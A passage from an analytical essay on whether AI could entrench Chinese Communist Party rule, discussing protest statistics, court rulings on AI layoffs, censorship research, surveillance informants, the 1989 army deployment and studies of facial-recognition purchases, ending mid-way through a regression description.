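If the ruler can pay at most 10 in one year, payments alone will work in the first two rows but not in the last two, where the ruler has to share power or use force. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why nineteenth-century Germany could expand social insurance without real democracy. Its socialist movement was so well organized that workers could expect to remain a threat, which made the promise of future benefits believable.

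Strong, permanent organizations can make a bargain between citizens and the Party safer for both sides. The Party bans them, which lowers the immediate risk of revolt but also makes its promises less credible. AI could make those promises much less credible if people came to believe that they would soon permanently lose the ability to revolt. A promise of generous payments in 2040 would mean little to someone who expected to have no way to enforce it.

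### What Chinese people protest about

There is no full public count of protests in China. Since June 2022, the US organization Freedom House has collected reports from news media, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Its *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) records 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Labor protests rose by 58%. The table adds figures from *Issue 12* (2026) and from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's (2026) report on the issue after that.

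| Period | Events | Change from a year earlier | Led by workers | Led by homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% | 54% | 22% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% | 24% | 36% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% | 44% | 27% |

The fall in recorded protests in 2026 may reflect censorship rather than fewer protests. In February, China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide posts that stir up "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. If censorship also halved the count of protests, the true figure for April to June would be about 1,700, compared with 1,540 recorded a year earlier. Doubling the count probably overcorrects, because Freedom House has other sources and several posts can describe the same protest. Still, the data cannot show whether protests fell.

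Collecting this information is also dangerous. The citizen journalist Feng Rui, who writes as Xiao Wu, disappeared in September 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) says police in Guangzhou have reportedly detained him, and that sources link this to a review of labor-rights incidents he helped compile.

Most of the labor protests are about unpaid wages, and in the third quarter of 2026 more than half took place on construction sites. These workers have often finished the job already, so they have no work to withhold. They gather outside a company or government office, and in about 2% of cases threaten to jump from a building. This gives them leverage because officials want the disturbance to end. Automation would not necessarily remove this leverage, since homeowners and villagers have it too. Together, those two groups led more than a third of that quarter's protests.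 Since 2022, Freedom House has recorded more than 1,100 protests over land seizures and forced relocation.

Almost all these protests make limited demands, such as back pay, lower management fees or compensation for a house. They show that people will take risks to recover something the authorities agree they are owed, but not that they would join a revolt. Such protests also seem to have become riskier. Freedom House found some form of repression in at least 25% of labor protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13% in 2023, though better reporting could explain some of the increase.

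Repression can also bring more people out. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested because they thought officials had responded too weakly to the violent bullying of a girl. Police cracked down on a crowd of hundreds, and that evening thousands came out, some chanting "give us back democracy". The police then cleared them too. Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which hundreds of people gathered after one person's suffering or, in one case, cruelty to animals. To prevent all such protests, a government would have to prevent the mistakes that start them or make people too frightened to react.

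### Shenzhen in 2018 and the protests of November 2022

The Party often tolerates a protest at one workplace, but it is much harsher when people try to build an organization. In 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, complained about fines and underpaid housing contributions. They tried to set up a branch within the official union system that they would run themselves. Jasic fired several organizers, and police detained about 30 workers and supporters in July.

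Marxist students from Peking University and other elite universities came to support them. In August, police raided the students' lodgings and took away about 50 people, and detentions of students and labor activists continued into the following year. The Party had educated these students in Marxism but could not accept their alliance with factory workers. In terms of the worked example, the crackdown reduced the chance that a future revolt would succeed, though no one was yet planning one.

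The Party did give way in 2022, partly because of protests against zero-Covid, its policy of stopping every outbreak. Under the policy, cities locked down for weeks or months. On November 24 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the escape and the rescue, which officials denied. Over the next few days people protested in Urumqi, Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and at dozens of universities. Many held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to step down. On December 7 the government dropped most restrictions.

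The timing suggests that the protests worked, but zero-Covid may have been failing anyway. The government had already loosened some rules on November 11, and local governments were running short of money. Omicron was spreading faster than the controls could stop it, and daily cases reached a record of about 40,000 in late November. Michael Ryan of the World Health Organization said in December that the disease had been spreading intensively before the restrictions ended. The protests may therefore have affected only how the leaders ended the policy.

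The most plausible reading is that the protests brought forward the end of zero-Covid, perhaps by weeks or months. If the virus had been the only reason to end the policy, the government would have had a strong incentive to wait until it had vaccinated more old people and stocked up on medicine. Nobody outside the leadership knows what the leaders discussed, so this remains a guess. The Party changed the policy but still punished some of the people who had opposed it, with police detaining some protesters in the following weeks.

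Zero-Covid was also unusually vulnerable to refusal. It required hundreds of millions of people to line up for tests and stay indoors, and a huge number of local workers and volunteers to enforce this. When both groups got tired of the policy, the leadership had no substitute for their cooperation. A policy that AI and robots could carry out by themselves would be harder to stop this way.

### AI job losses as a live test

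The government's response to AI job losses shows how it treats workers before AI has replaced most of them. State media had softened their language about people who feared automation before the first important ruling came in December 2025. A Beijing technology company had switched to AI for collecting map data, closed the department that had done the work and dismissed an employee. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful.

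In the Hangzhou case, the employee checked the quality of AI models' work for 25,000 yuan a month. After the company automated the checking, it offered him a job at 15,000 and fired him when he refused. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in objective circumstances". Zhang Ying (2026), writing for *Internet Law Review*, explains that the court did not count AI as such a change because the company had chosen to adopt it. The court published its ruling just before May Day among its "typical examples" of protecting AI companies and workers, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

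A Guangzhou court ruled similarly in a graphic designer's case, noting that the company still employed other designers, had not offered the designer any training in working with AI, and had negotiated only about severance pay. Zhang Ying concludes from these cases that an employer should be able to prove that the job has permanently disappeared, that the company has tried retraining and transfers, and that its offer was reasonable.

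Companies can get around these rulings fairly easily by blaming poor performance or a reorganization instead of AI. They can also have three people with AI do the work of ten, so that the job still exists and no single dismissal looks unlawful. An employer that admits it is replacing someone with AI is therefore more likely to lose in court than one that hides it. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) reports that firms are cutting jobs quietly and avoiding mass layoffs for the sake of stability. Even the worker who won in Hangzhou had not found a comparable job more than a year later.

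National policy followed in October 2026. The State Council's *Opinion No. 29* (2026) tells officials to introduce AI first where work is dangerous or workers are scarce, and to be careful about its scope and speed in industries that employ many people. When certain AI projects could eliminate many jobs, the officials reviewing them are also supposed to assess that risk. Under the opinion, companies should "explore" an unemployment buffer period, in which they warn affected workers early and help them find other work.

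None of this creates a binding duty. The opinion does not define a large effect on employment, set a penalty or specify who will pay for the buffer period. Zhang Ying expects firmer rules within a year or two. The online retailer JD.com illustrates the scale of the problem. It plans to train 700,000 delivery and other manual workers to maintain robots, but expects to need only about 10,000 people for those jobs.

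The Party could be doing this because it wants to help workers or because it is afraid of them. *Opinion No. 29* supports both readings. It calls employment the most basic part of people's livelihood, but it also adds AI job losses to the risks covered by the government's system for preventing mass unemployment, and tells agencies to respond jointly to AI-related labor disputes. There had been no wave of anti-AI protest, and Freedom House's reports attribute recent protests mainly to wages, housing and land. So the Party seems to have acted early, which could reflect either concern for workers or skill at anticipating trouble.

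An experiment suggests that fear matters a lot in how Chinese local governments respond to citizens. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help with welfare payments to the websites of about 2,100 counties. Around a third replied to an ordinary request with no threat, so fear cannot explain everything. The reply rate was 8 to 10 percentage points higher when the writer hinted at organizing a protest, and a threat to complain to higher officials had a similar effect. Claiming to be a loyal Party member made no clear difference.

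In the AI cases, the Party is probably motivated by both concern for workers and fear of unrest, and the two cannot be distinguished while they lead to the same policy. If the Party became safe from unrest, it might still protect workers out of concern, but it would no longer have fear as a reason to do so. A more informative test would be whether the government enforces its new advice against profitable AI companies, especially in places where nobody is protesting.

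### Between mass layoffs and a secure regime

The most dangerous period for the Party would be after AI had put many people out of work but before it had made revolt hopeless. People without jobs would have much less reason to support the system and less to lose by opposing it. Suppose the prize in the worked example has doubled to 100, the chance of success is still 0.2, and the cost of revolt has fallen from 5 to 2. Citizens could then demand 18 instead of 5. At the same time, the government might be losing payroll contributions and not yet have found a way to tax AI.

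The Party could respond by slowing automation down, supporting displaced workers or cracking down early. Its advice to be careful in labor-intensive industries is a mild form of slowing down. But slowing down might leave China behind foreign rivals, and displaced workers might not trust a promise of support if they thought they were about to lose their leverage. They would be in the bottom row of the table of yearly payments, where the regime has to hand over everything at once. Citizens would therefore have a reason to act while they still had leverage, and a Party that expected this would have a reason to crack down first.

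Around the turn of the century, Chinese state firms laid off at least 30 million workers, about 4% of the country's workforce. In March 2002 tens of thousands of them protested in the northeastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang, and two of the leaders in Liaoyang went to prison. The protests stayed local, but the private sector was growing quickly at the time, and many younger workers could find other jobs. If AI were replacing workers across the economy, fewer such jobs would be available.

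Unemployment might also make people less able to organize. Workers who lose their jobs stop meeting every day, and the Party allows no independent unions that could keep them in touch. Selena Guo of China Policy told ChinaTalk that most people are worried about missing out on new skills, and the newsletter concludes that AI anxiety makes people compete more than it unites them. That could change if people stopped believing they could win the competition. In a survey by the Tencent Research Institute, nearly 80% of respondents feared that AI would reduce the value of their skills, and younger people reported more anxiety about their careers.

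The transition could therefore harden the Party's rule even if the Party eventually became very secure. Fear during the transition would give it a reason to ban more groups, censor more complaints and arrest more organizers. It could relax these controls later, but the people who might have forced it to do so would have lost their organizations and much of their leverage.

### Whether a shrinking workforce would soften the blow

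China's workforce is shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. The population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, and the large groups born in the 1960s and early 1970s are reaching retirement. One ChinaTalk reader objected that treating AI mainly as a threat to jobs ignores this decline. Machines could do work that nobody is available to do, and court rulings that protect existing jobs could hinder automation the country needs.

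How much this helps depends on how fast AI replaces people. If the workforce of 730 million shrank by 1% a year, about 660 million people would be working or looking for work after ten years.

| Net loss of jobs each year | Jobs left after ten years | People without work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 660 million | None beyond today's unemployed |
| 2% | 596 million | 64 million, or 10% of the workforce |
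| 5% | 437 million | 223 million, or 34% of the workforce |

In this example, slow automation would cause no extra unemployment, and the remaining workers could even gain bargaining power because they would be scarce. If automation eliminated 2% of jobs a year, population decline would offset about half of the losses, but the number of people without work would still be more than twice the number laid off by state firms. At 5% a year, it would offset less than a quarter. Labor's share of income could fall to a twentieth within a decade or two only if AI replaced workers far faster than they retired, or if wages collapsed.

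The people who retire also won't be the ones AI replaces first. Many of them work on farms and building sites, while AI so far mostly threatens the office jobs that young people have studied for. More than 12 million students graduate from Chinese universities and colleges each year. The jobs that retiring manual workers leave will help unemployed office workers only if they are willing to do manual work. China has also begun raising its retirement ages, which will keep older people in the workforce longer.

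If AI spread slowly, population decline would give the Party more time, which could help it get through the dangerous period without a crisis. But population decline would do much less to preserve citizens' leverage. A country can avoid mass unemployment by replacing each retiring worker with a machine, but after a generation, far fewer people could hurt the government by refusing to work.

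## Why growth has required some freedom

The Party has an economic reason to leave people some freedom, besides the trouble they could cause. Frightened people invest less, share fewer ideas and hide bad news, so an economy that depends on people tends to grow more slowly under heavy control. If AI did the inventing and reported problems, the Party could tighten its control with less harm to growth.

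### The king's dilemma

David Yang describes a trade-off for the Party in which more control means less information. After Mao, the Party gave up some control in exchange for information, but it also found ways to get more of both.

Most of these methods make open information less dangerous. The state sets the school curriculum, and one change to it shifted what students said they believed, even years later. People can get around the filter that blocks many foreign websites, but most never try because they don't expect to find anything worth the effort. The government also posts hundreds of millions of comments a year to draw attention away from sensitive subjects.

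Tight control holds back innovation and growth, but loosening it may bring down the regime. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called this the "king's dilemma". In her book *Autocracy 2.0* and in Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), Jennifer Lind of Dartmouth College argues that China found a way out, which she calls "smart authoritarianism". The Party limits repression where it would do the most economic damage. It let scientists and businesspeople travel, gave private firms and universities room to work under its oversight, and came to rely more on selective, early coercion than on open violence. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

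Bequelin (2026), reviewing the book in *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, doubts that repression has become milder. He points to the crackdown in Xinjiang and to the political scientist Minxin Pei's argument that the Party now represses people before they can act. Bequelin also notes that South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore modernized in similar ways under very different governments. Cheap exports, a huge home market and investors from the diaspora may explain much of China's success.

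The timing also fits poorly with Lind's theory, since China reached the top ten after more than a decade of tightening control under Xi Jinping. Lind acknowledges that Xi's focus on security has begun to hurt innovation, and the full damage may take years to appear. But the record so far suggests that engineers need the freedom to work, travel and start companies much more than the freedom to criticize the government.

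### What the Party learns from complaints

Yang cites a 2013 model by the political scientist Peter Lorentzen in which an autocrat tolerates small protests about economic grievances because they reveal who is angry. As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 towns, and the government doesn't know which are angry. An angry town will cause unrest that does 10 units of damage unless the government spends 1 unit to satisfy it. Permitting protests would reveal all the angry towns, but the disruption would do 15 units of damage.

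| Angry towns | Cost of ignoring everyone | Cost of satisfying every town | Cost of permitting protests and satisfying the angry towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 16 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 35 |
| 95 | 950 | 100 | 110 |

Permitting protests is the government's best option only in the middle row. Lorentzen's model likewise predicts the most protest when discontent is moderate. A government learns little from protests if few towns are angry, or if so many are that it already knows discontent is widespread.

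Censorship in China has followed a similar logic. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% overall. The researchers identified the event behind each of 87 bursts of discussion and compared removal rates during the burst with those at other times. The rate rose by 27 percentage points on average for events that involved or might lead to collective action, but fell slightly for news and government policy.

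Whether a post praised or attacked the government made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of both supportive and critical posts during three collective-action events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, and about 10% of both during three policy debates. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and greedy, but removed one that defended the state's compensation for demolished homes, because it discussed a bombing over demolitions. They even targeted a rumor that salt protected against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops.

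*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains why a ruler might draw the line there. Most people may already know that a policy is unpopular, but collective action becomes possible when they also know that others know it and are likely to act.

The 2011 study could not measure self-censorship or posts that filters blocked before publication, and it predates Xi's rule. In February 2026, the internet regulator ordered the removal of posts that stir up "negative feelings," a category far broader than calls to gather, so the Party now seems willing to lose some of this information.

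Social media posts can also give the government advance warning of strikes. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They tested a simple alarm that went off whenever anyone in a city used a word connected with strikes. It went off the day before 115 of 130 strikes. But it also went off on 30% of days across all the cities, so only about one alarm in 900 came before a known strike. They estimated that reading the posts behind every alarm over three years would take 2,080 hours, or one person's working year.

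The same posts were less useful for catching corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who later faced corruption charges with 480 similar ones who did not. Only 67 of the 200 had been accused in posts at least two months before they were charged. If the government had investigated every official with at least one such post, 35% of those investigated would have been officials it later charged, compared with 27% of those it left alone. The number of accusations was more informative, averaging 3.9 for the charged officials and 0.4 for the others.

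Tolerance carries risks for the government. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found that social media helped protests and strikes spread from city to city between 2009 and 2017 despite strict censorship. Local governments could sometimes use information from social media to limit protests. When people in Chengdu called for a Saturday protest against a chemical plant in 2013, the city made that weekend working days and told students to be in school. A few hundred people came, while a similar protest in Kunming that day drew more than 10,000.

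How much criticism a ruler will tolerate in exchange for information may depend on where the state's income comes from. King and colleagues cite research by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, who argue that dictators with few natural resources allow freer media because it makes their officials perform better. If so, AI income could weaken this reason for tolerating criticism.

### What AI could find out without asking

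Whether AI would make banning protests worthwhile depends heavily on its accuracy. In the earlier example with 20 angry towns, if AI could find them all at a cost of 2 without any protests, the government's total cost would fall from 35 to 22, and it could ban protests. If AI missed one angry town, the total would be 31, still less than 35. If it missed two, the total would be 40, and permitting protests would again be the better choice.

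AI would probably do best with physical facts. Satellites can count ships and measure crops, power meters show whether a factory is running, and sensors record pollution. Local officials have long been able to distort such information. *Juking the Stats* explains that superiors use economic statistics as a shortcut for judging officials, which gives the officials a reason to manipulate the numbers. The political scientist Margaret Roberts told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI could reduce a government's dependence on people whose incentives differ from its own.

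*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials could still interfere with the system, suppressing alerts when Beijing wants calm or inflating them when it wants vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly took Covid health codes, which were meant to report infections, and turned them red for bank customers to stop them traveling to protest about frozen deposits. Beijing could make such interference harder by running its own sensors and comparing several sources, but it would still need people to install and maintain the equipment.

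Opinions that people hide are a harder problem. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Eddie Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese company's model for scoring political sensitivity. Because people censor themselves, the posts contained too few examples of what they might say in a crisis. Adding more such posts barely helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

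Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses speech, the less its AI can learn from what people say. Roberts told Truex that the weakness could matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly start saying things the system has never seen. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign data is only a partial remedy, because people inside China use different slang and coded phrases, and that human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases.

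In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Eddie Yang says that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. He seems right about opinions that nobody expresses, but is probably too pessimistic about coded speech. The model in his experiment sorted posts by sensitivity, whereas today's language models are trained on far more text, including uncensored Chinese, and can often work out a new pun from its context. AI could also learn from what people do. If families move their savings abroad or young workers stop applying for a certain job, the government can see that something is wrong without anyone saying so.

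But a worker who stays quiet may be content, afraid or waiting for others to move first, and his behavior on an ordinary day would not show which. Some workers may not know what they would do in a crowd. The government could ask them through a friendly chatbot, and many would answer honestly at first, but they would become more careful once they learned who was reading the answers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that real opponents are rare. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom 100 are a genuine threat. It would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 10,000 harmless people. They conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. Greater accuracy would change it, since a system that was 99.99% accurate would flag only about 100 harmless people. False alarms also matter less when they lead to a second reading rather than an arrest. The strike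 alarm on Weibo was wrong far more often, yet one person could have checked it.

This leaves the risk that a ruler trusts the system too much. A frightened population produces reassuring data, the AI turns it into a precise forecast, and the leadership sees no reason to change course. Under Mao, everyone at least had grounds to suspect that local officials were lying. The Party could reduce the risk by keeping an uncensored model for its own use, much as it already runs opinion polls that only officials may read. But the model would still have to be trained on some honest speech, and the easiest way to get it is from a public that isn't too afraid to complain.

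### If AI did the research and ran the firms

Research needs open information, and until now that has meant giving people access to it. A chemist who can read foreign journals and travel to conferences can also read foreign news and move abroad. If AI systems did the research, the Party could give them every scientific paper, and even the whole uncensored internet, inside a data center while keeping the public behind a stricter filter.

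Much of China's strength would carry over easily to an AI economy. Lind stresses process innovation, where a firm cuts a few seconds or dollars from making or delivering something. AI could look for such savings in a factory's own data, which requires neither free speech nor foreign travel.

Censorship does not seem to have harmed Chinese models much in technical work. Jennifer Pan said in the interview with Truex that they perform very well in many fields and that most of their tasks have nothing to do with politics. But politics can come up anywhere. When she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation once Mao Zedong came up. Such a fault is more serious in software that other companies build on than in a tourist's chat. A state research center could avoid the problem by using models without those restrictions.

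In some industries, control already helps innovation. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a loop in which surveillance produces data, the data speeds up AI research, and better AI improves surveillance. David Yang reports that firms supplying facial recognition to the police gain access to government data, which also helps them develop commercial products. These firms have less reason to fear that the state will seize their business, because the state needs their products.

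AI that ran companies would weaken another restraint on the government. Human entrepreneurs work hard and risk their savings only if they expect to keep some of the reward, so a government that wants enterprise has to leave property alone most of the time. An AI manager would work without that assurance, and if the state supplied the capital, there would be no private investors to scare off. But officials may prefer to keep a failing project alive with the state's money, whereas private investors stop funding bad ideas when they lose their own. An AI manager could not prevent this if officials made the final decision.

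Honest inquiry would remain most valuable where the results could embarrass the Party, as in economics, public health and food safety. A model barred from concluding that a national policy has failed would be bad at economics, even if it was good at chemistry. The leadership could use an unrestricted model in private, but this would help only if leaders consulted it themselves or the people running it dared to pass on its results.

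### The crackdowns on private firms

The Party's treatment of private companies since 2020 is a good test of how much the need for growth has restrained it. In November 2020, regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. In 2021 the government fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and limited children to about three hours of online games a week. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing firm Didi 8 billion yuan.

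The government had ordinary reasons for some of this. Ant's lending carried financial risks, Alibaba had abused its market power, and tutoring was a heavy expense for parents. Other governments regulate such things too, but the speed and severity here were unusual, and the losses were large. New Oriental, a leading tutoring company, dismissed 60,000 people. Alibaba's shares lost about four fifths of their value in two years, although zero-Covid and rising interest rates also contributed. Yang sees early signs that investors, fearing sudden policy changes or the loss of their assets, became reluctant to commit money even outside the industries directly affected.

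If a strong version of the growth argument were right, the Party would not have done this. Lind's version fits the campaign better, since it mostly hit consumer services, while makers of chips, batteries and industrial robots kept their support. The leaders apparently thought they could do without some of the profits from games and tutoring, but they misjudged how far the fear would spread.

They then tried to repair the damage. In March 2022, after share prices slumped, Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the campaign against the big internet platforms soon, and an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong rose 22% that day. In July 2023, soon after urban youth unemployment reached a record 21.3%, the Party and the government issued 31 measures to support private business. Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, with Ma in the audience, and a law promoting the private economy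 took effect that May.

So the need for growth did restrain the Party, but late and only in part. Liu made his promise about 16 months after Ant's share sale was halted, and the Party gave up very little power. Ma had surrendered control of Ant, Party organizations stayed inside private firms, and the new law depends on courts that answer to the Party. The leadership could withdraw its reassurance to entrepreneurs whenever it needed them less.

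### How much of the restraint AI could remove

The need for growth has mainly limited how widely and how long the Party represses people whose work it values. It has helped protect scientists' foreign contacts, most private property and a good deal of online complaint. It has protected people much less when leaders thought they could do without their economic contribution, and it did not prevent the mass detention of Uyghurs.

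Suppression reduces a government's revenue less when less of that revenue comes from labor, and it reduces growth less when less of the growth comes from people. Suppose heavier control cuts the growth that comes from people's work and ideas by a quarter. If people produce all of an economy's 4% annual growth, the rate falls to 3%, and after 20 years the economy is 18% smaller than it would have been. If AI produces three quarters of the growth and control doesn't affect that part, the rate falls only to 3.75%, and the economy ends up 5% smaller. A leadership that fears for its survival might accept even the 18% loss, and it would hardly notice a 5% loss spread over 20 years.

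With AI, inventors and entrepreneurs would probably lose their protection first, because the Party protects them for what they produce. The Party could tolerate small complaints for longer, because it would still want to know about a cheating employer or a corrupt county official, and letting people report them does it little harm. But it can get most of that information from private petitions and hotlines, where people complain to the state and not to each other.

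## Police, soldiers and officials whom AI could replace

Even if heavier control did little harm to the economy, people would still have to carry it out. The Party relies on police, soldiers, censors, informants and local officials, and any of them can disobey. If AI could do their work, this limit on the Party's power would weaken too.

### Why rulers fear the people who protect them

Enforcers can refuse an order or carry it out too slowly to matter. They can warn a target, leak documents, take bribes or use their powers for their own ends, as officials in Henan did when they turned bank customers' health codes red. They can also be off duty, as many officials were when the protests of November 2022 spread on a Saturday. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Rachel Cheung in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from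 Beijing, where the Politburo did not meet that day. He thinks other people will copy a protest if the government does not crack down within 24 hours.

A ruler's enforcers can also take power themselves. A force strong enough to protect the ruler from everyone else is strong enough to remove the ruler, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Suppose a leader can choose the strength of the security forces, s, from 0 (no force at all) to 1 (as strong as possible), and that the yearly risk of losing power is:

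risk = 20% × (1 − s) + c × s²

The first part is the risk from the public, which falls as the force gets stronger. The second part is the risk from the force itself, and c is the chance that a force at full strength would overthrow the leader. The numbers are made up.

| Strength of the force | Risk from the public | Total risk if c is 20% | Total risk if c is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
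| Half | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| Full | 0% | 20% | 5% |

If c is 20%, the leader is safest with a force of medium strength but still faces some danger from the public. If machines reduced c to 5%, the leader would be safest with the strongest force available.

A ruler cannot rely on money alone to get officers to put down protests. Yang points out that a ruler's promises to the army are no more binding than promises to citizens, so officers have less reason to take the risk.

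The Party has other ways to control its officers. The army belongs to the Party rather than the state, political commissars share command with military officers, and the paramilitary police are a separate force. The Party also purges officers often. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The usual charge is corruption, but Pei told Cheung that he looks further down the list of offenses for phrases such as "unauthorized organizational activities", which may mean the official was building his own network.

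### The army in 1989

China's leaders declared martial law in May 1989, after weeks of protests around Tiananmen Square. When the first troops tried to enter Beijing, crowds blocked their trucks and argued with the soldiers, and the troops pulled back. The Central Military Commission eventually mobilized at least 22 divisions from 13 armies, or roughly 300,000 troops. On the night of June 3, troops shot their way through the city, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

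Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. A military court tried him in 1990, and he spent five years in prison. In November 2025 a six-hour video of the trial appeared online. According to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Xu told the court that the students were mixed in with the public. Newser's *Secret Trial Video Shows General Who Balked Over Tiananmen* (2025) reports that he hoped to avoid bloodshed and did not want history to remember him as "a sinner". The video leaked military details that the state had kept secret for 35 years.

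After Xu refused, the 38th Group Army went into Beijing without him and did much of the shooting. Soldiers from another army stopped short of the square and abandoned dozens of vehicles, but other units got through. The leaders had called up far more troops than they needed to clear the square, so they could do without the ones who refused.

Still, depending on soldiers delayed the leadership by two weeks and left it unsure how many officers would follow Xu's example. A crowd could not have delayed an automated force by talking to it.

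### The people behind Chinese surveillance

After 1989 the Party worked to stop protests before they began, a strategy that Pei calls "preventive repression". In his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that this strategy depends more on people than on technology. The table combines his estimates from a 2024 interview in The Diplomat, also titled *The Sentinel State*, and from a summary by Chinascope, a website on Chinese politics.

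| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Uniformed police | About 2 million |
| Domestic security agents, who handle political threats | About 100,000 |
| Ordinary informants | 10.2 to 15.8 million in the 2010s |
| "Special intelligence personnel" hired by the police | 560,000 in 2022 |
| "Eyes and ears" who work for neighborhood police officers | 830,000 to 1.2 million in any year |

China's domestic security force is small for such a large country. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 0.6% of the population, a share that would be 8.4 million people in China. Pei estimates that Chinese surveillance programs cover 0.76% to 0.91% of the population, or 11 to 13 million people. That is more than a hundred people for each domestic security agent, so people outside the force do most of the surveillance.

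Local Party organizations seem to recruit the ordinary informants, who include taxi drivers, shop owners, teachers and temple monks. Only about 3% of what they report concerns known enemies, such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest covers what is going on in society and where trouble may start. People agree to inform because the Party controls access to jobs and other opportunities and can punish those who refuse.

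According to a police record from Shaanxi province, about 10% of police informants there infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watch places such as libraries, railway stations and shopping malls, and the remaining half pass on whatever they hear. If the same shares applied across China, between 560,000 and 700,000 informants would be watching places, which cameras can already do quite well. The 140,000 to 180,000 who infiltrate groups would be harder to replace, except where those groups meet online.

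Under grid management, local governments divide neighborhoods into areas of about 1,000 people, each with a paid attendant who patrols it and reports problems with safety, sanitation or "social stability" through a phone app. Pei says the system works less well in practice than on paper, because attendants cost money and it is hard to combine what they report.

Pei considers surveillance technology fairly easy to defeat. People can wear masks, wrap their phones in foil, and whisper or turn on the television to beat a listening device, but none of this helps against an informant at the next desk. He may be underrating the technology, since a camera system that also recognized clothing and followed people from street to street would be harder to fool. His argument about cost is stronger. Cameras need constant cleaning and upgrading, and local governments, which pay for 85% of domestic security,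 are short of money. AI wealth could pay for the equipment, particularly if Beijing took over the cost from local governments.

In Pei's account, the system works well only while most people are content. It can monitor known threats but cannot foresee new ones. He thinks it could be overwhelmed if the share of the population that might cause trouble rose from 1% to 2%. Mass unemployment might easily cause such a rise. The state could not double its human informants overnight, but it could double its AI systems if it had enough computing power.

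Other governments can buy Chinese cameras and software, but Pei told China Leadership Monitor that they will not get the same level of surveillance, because "they cannot import the CCP". If his judgment is right, automating the cameras would replace only the easier part of the system.

### What facial recognition changed

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, measured what facial recognition did for local Chinese governments. They counted 9,267 cases of unrest (protests, demands or threats) in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports and classifies them. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition firms.

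First they asked whether unrest leads to purchases. For each prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it), they estimated:

AI purchases next quarter = b × unrest this quarter + prefecture effects + quarter effects + controls

The prefecture effects remove lasting differences between places, and the quarter effects remove changes that happened everywhere at once. The controls cover local income, population, government revenue and earlier AI purchases. The estimate of b was about 0.20, with both measures in standard deviations, so a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led to about 0.7 more contracts the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it.

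Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't directly affect whether the police want new software. They combined 18 weather measures, including rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest due to these conditions had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38.

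It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Places buy AI because they have unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in weather that favored it, and whether it rose less where the police already had more AI:

unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × AI) + prefecture effects + quarter effects + controls

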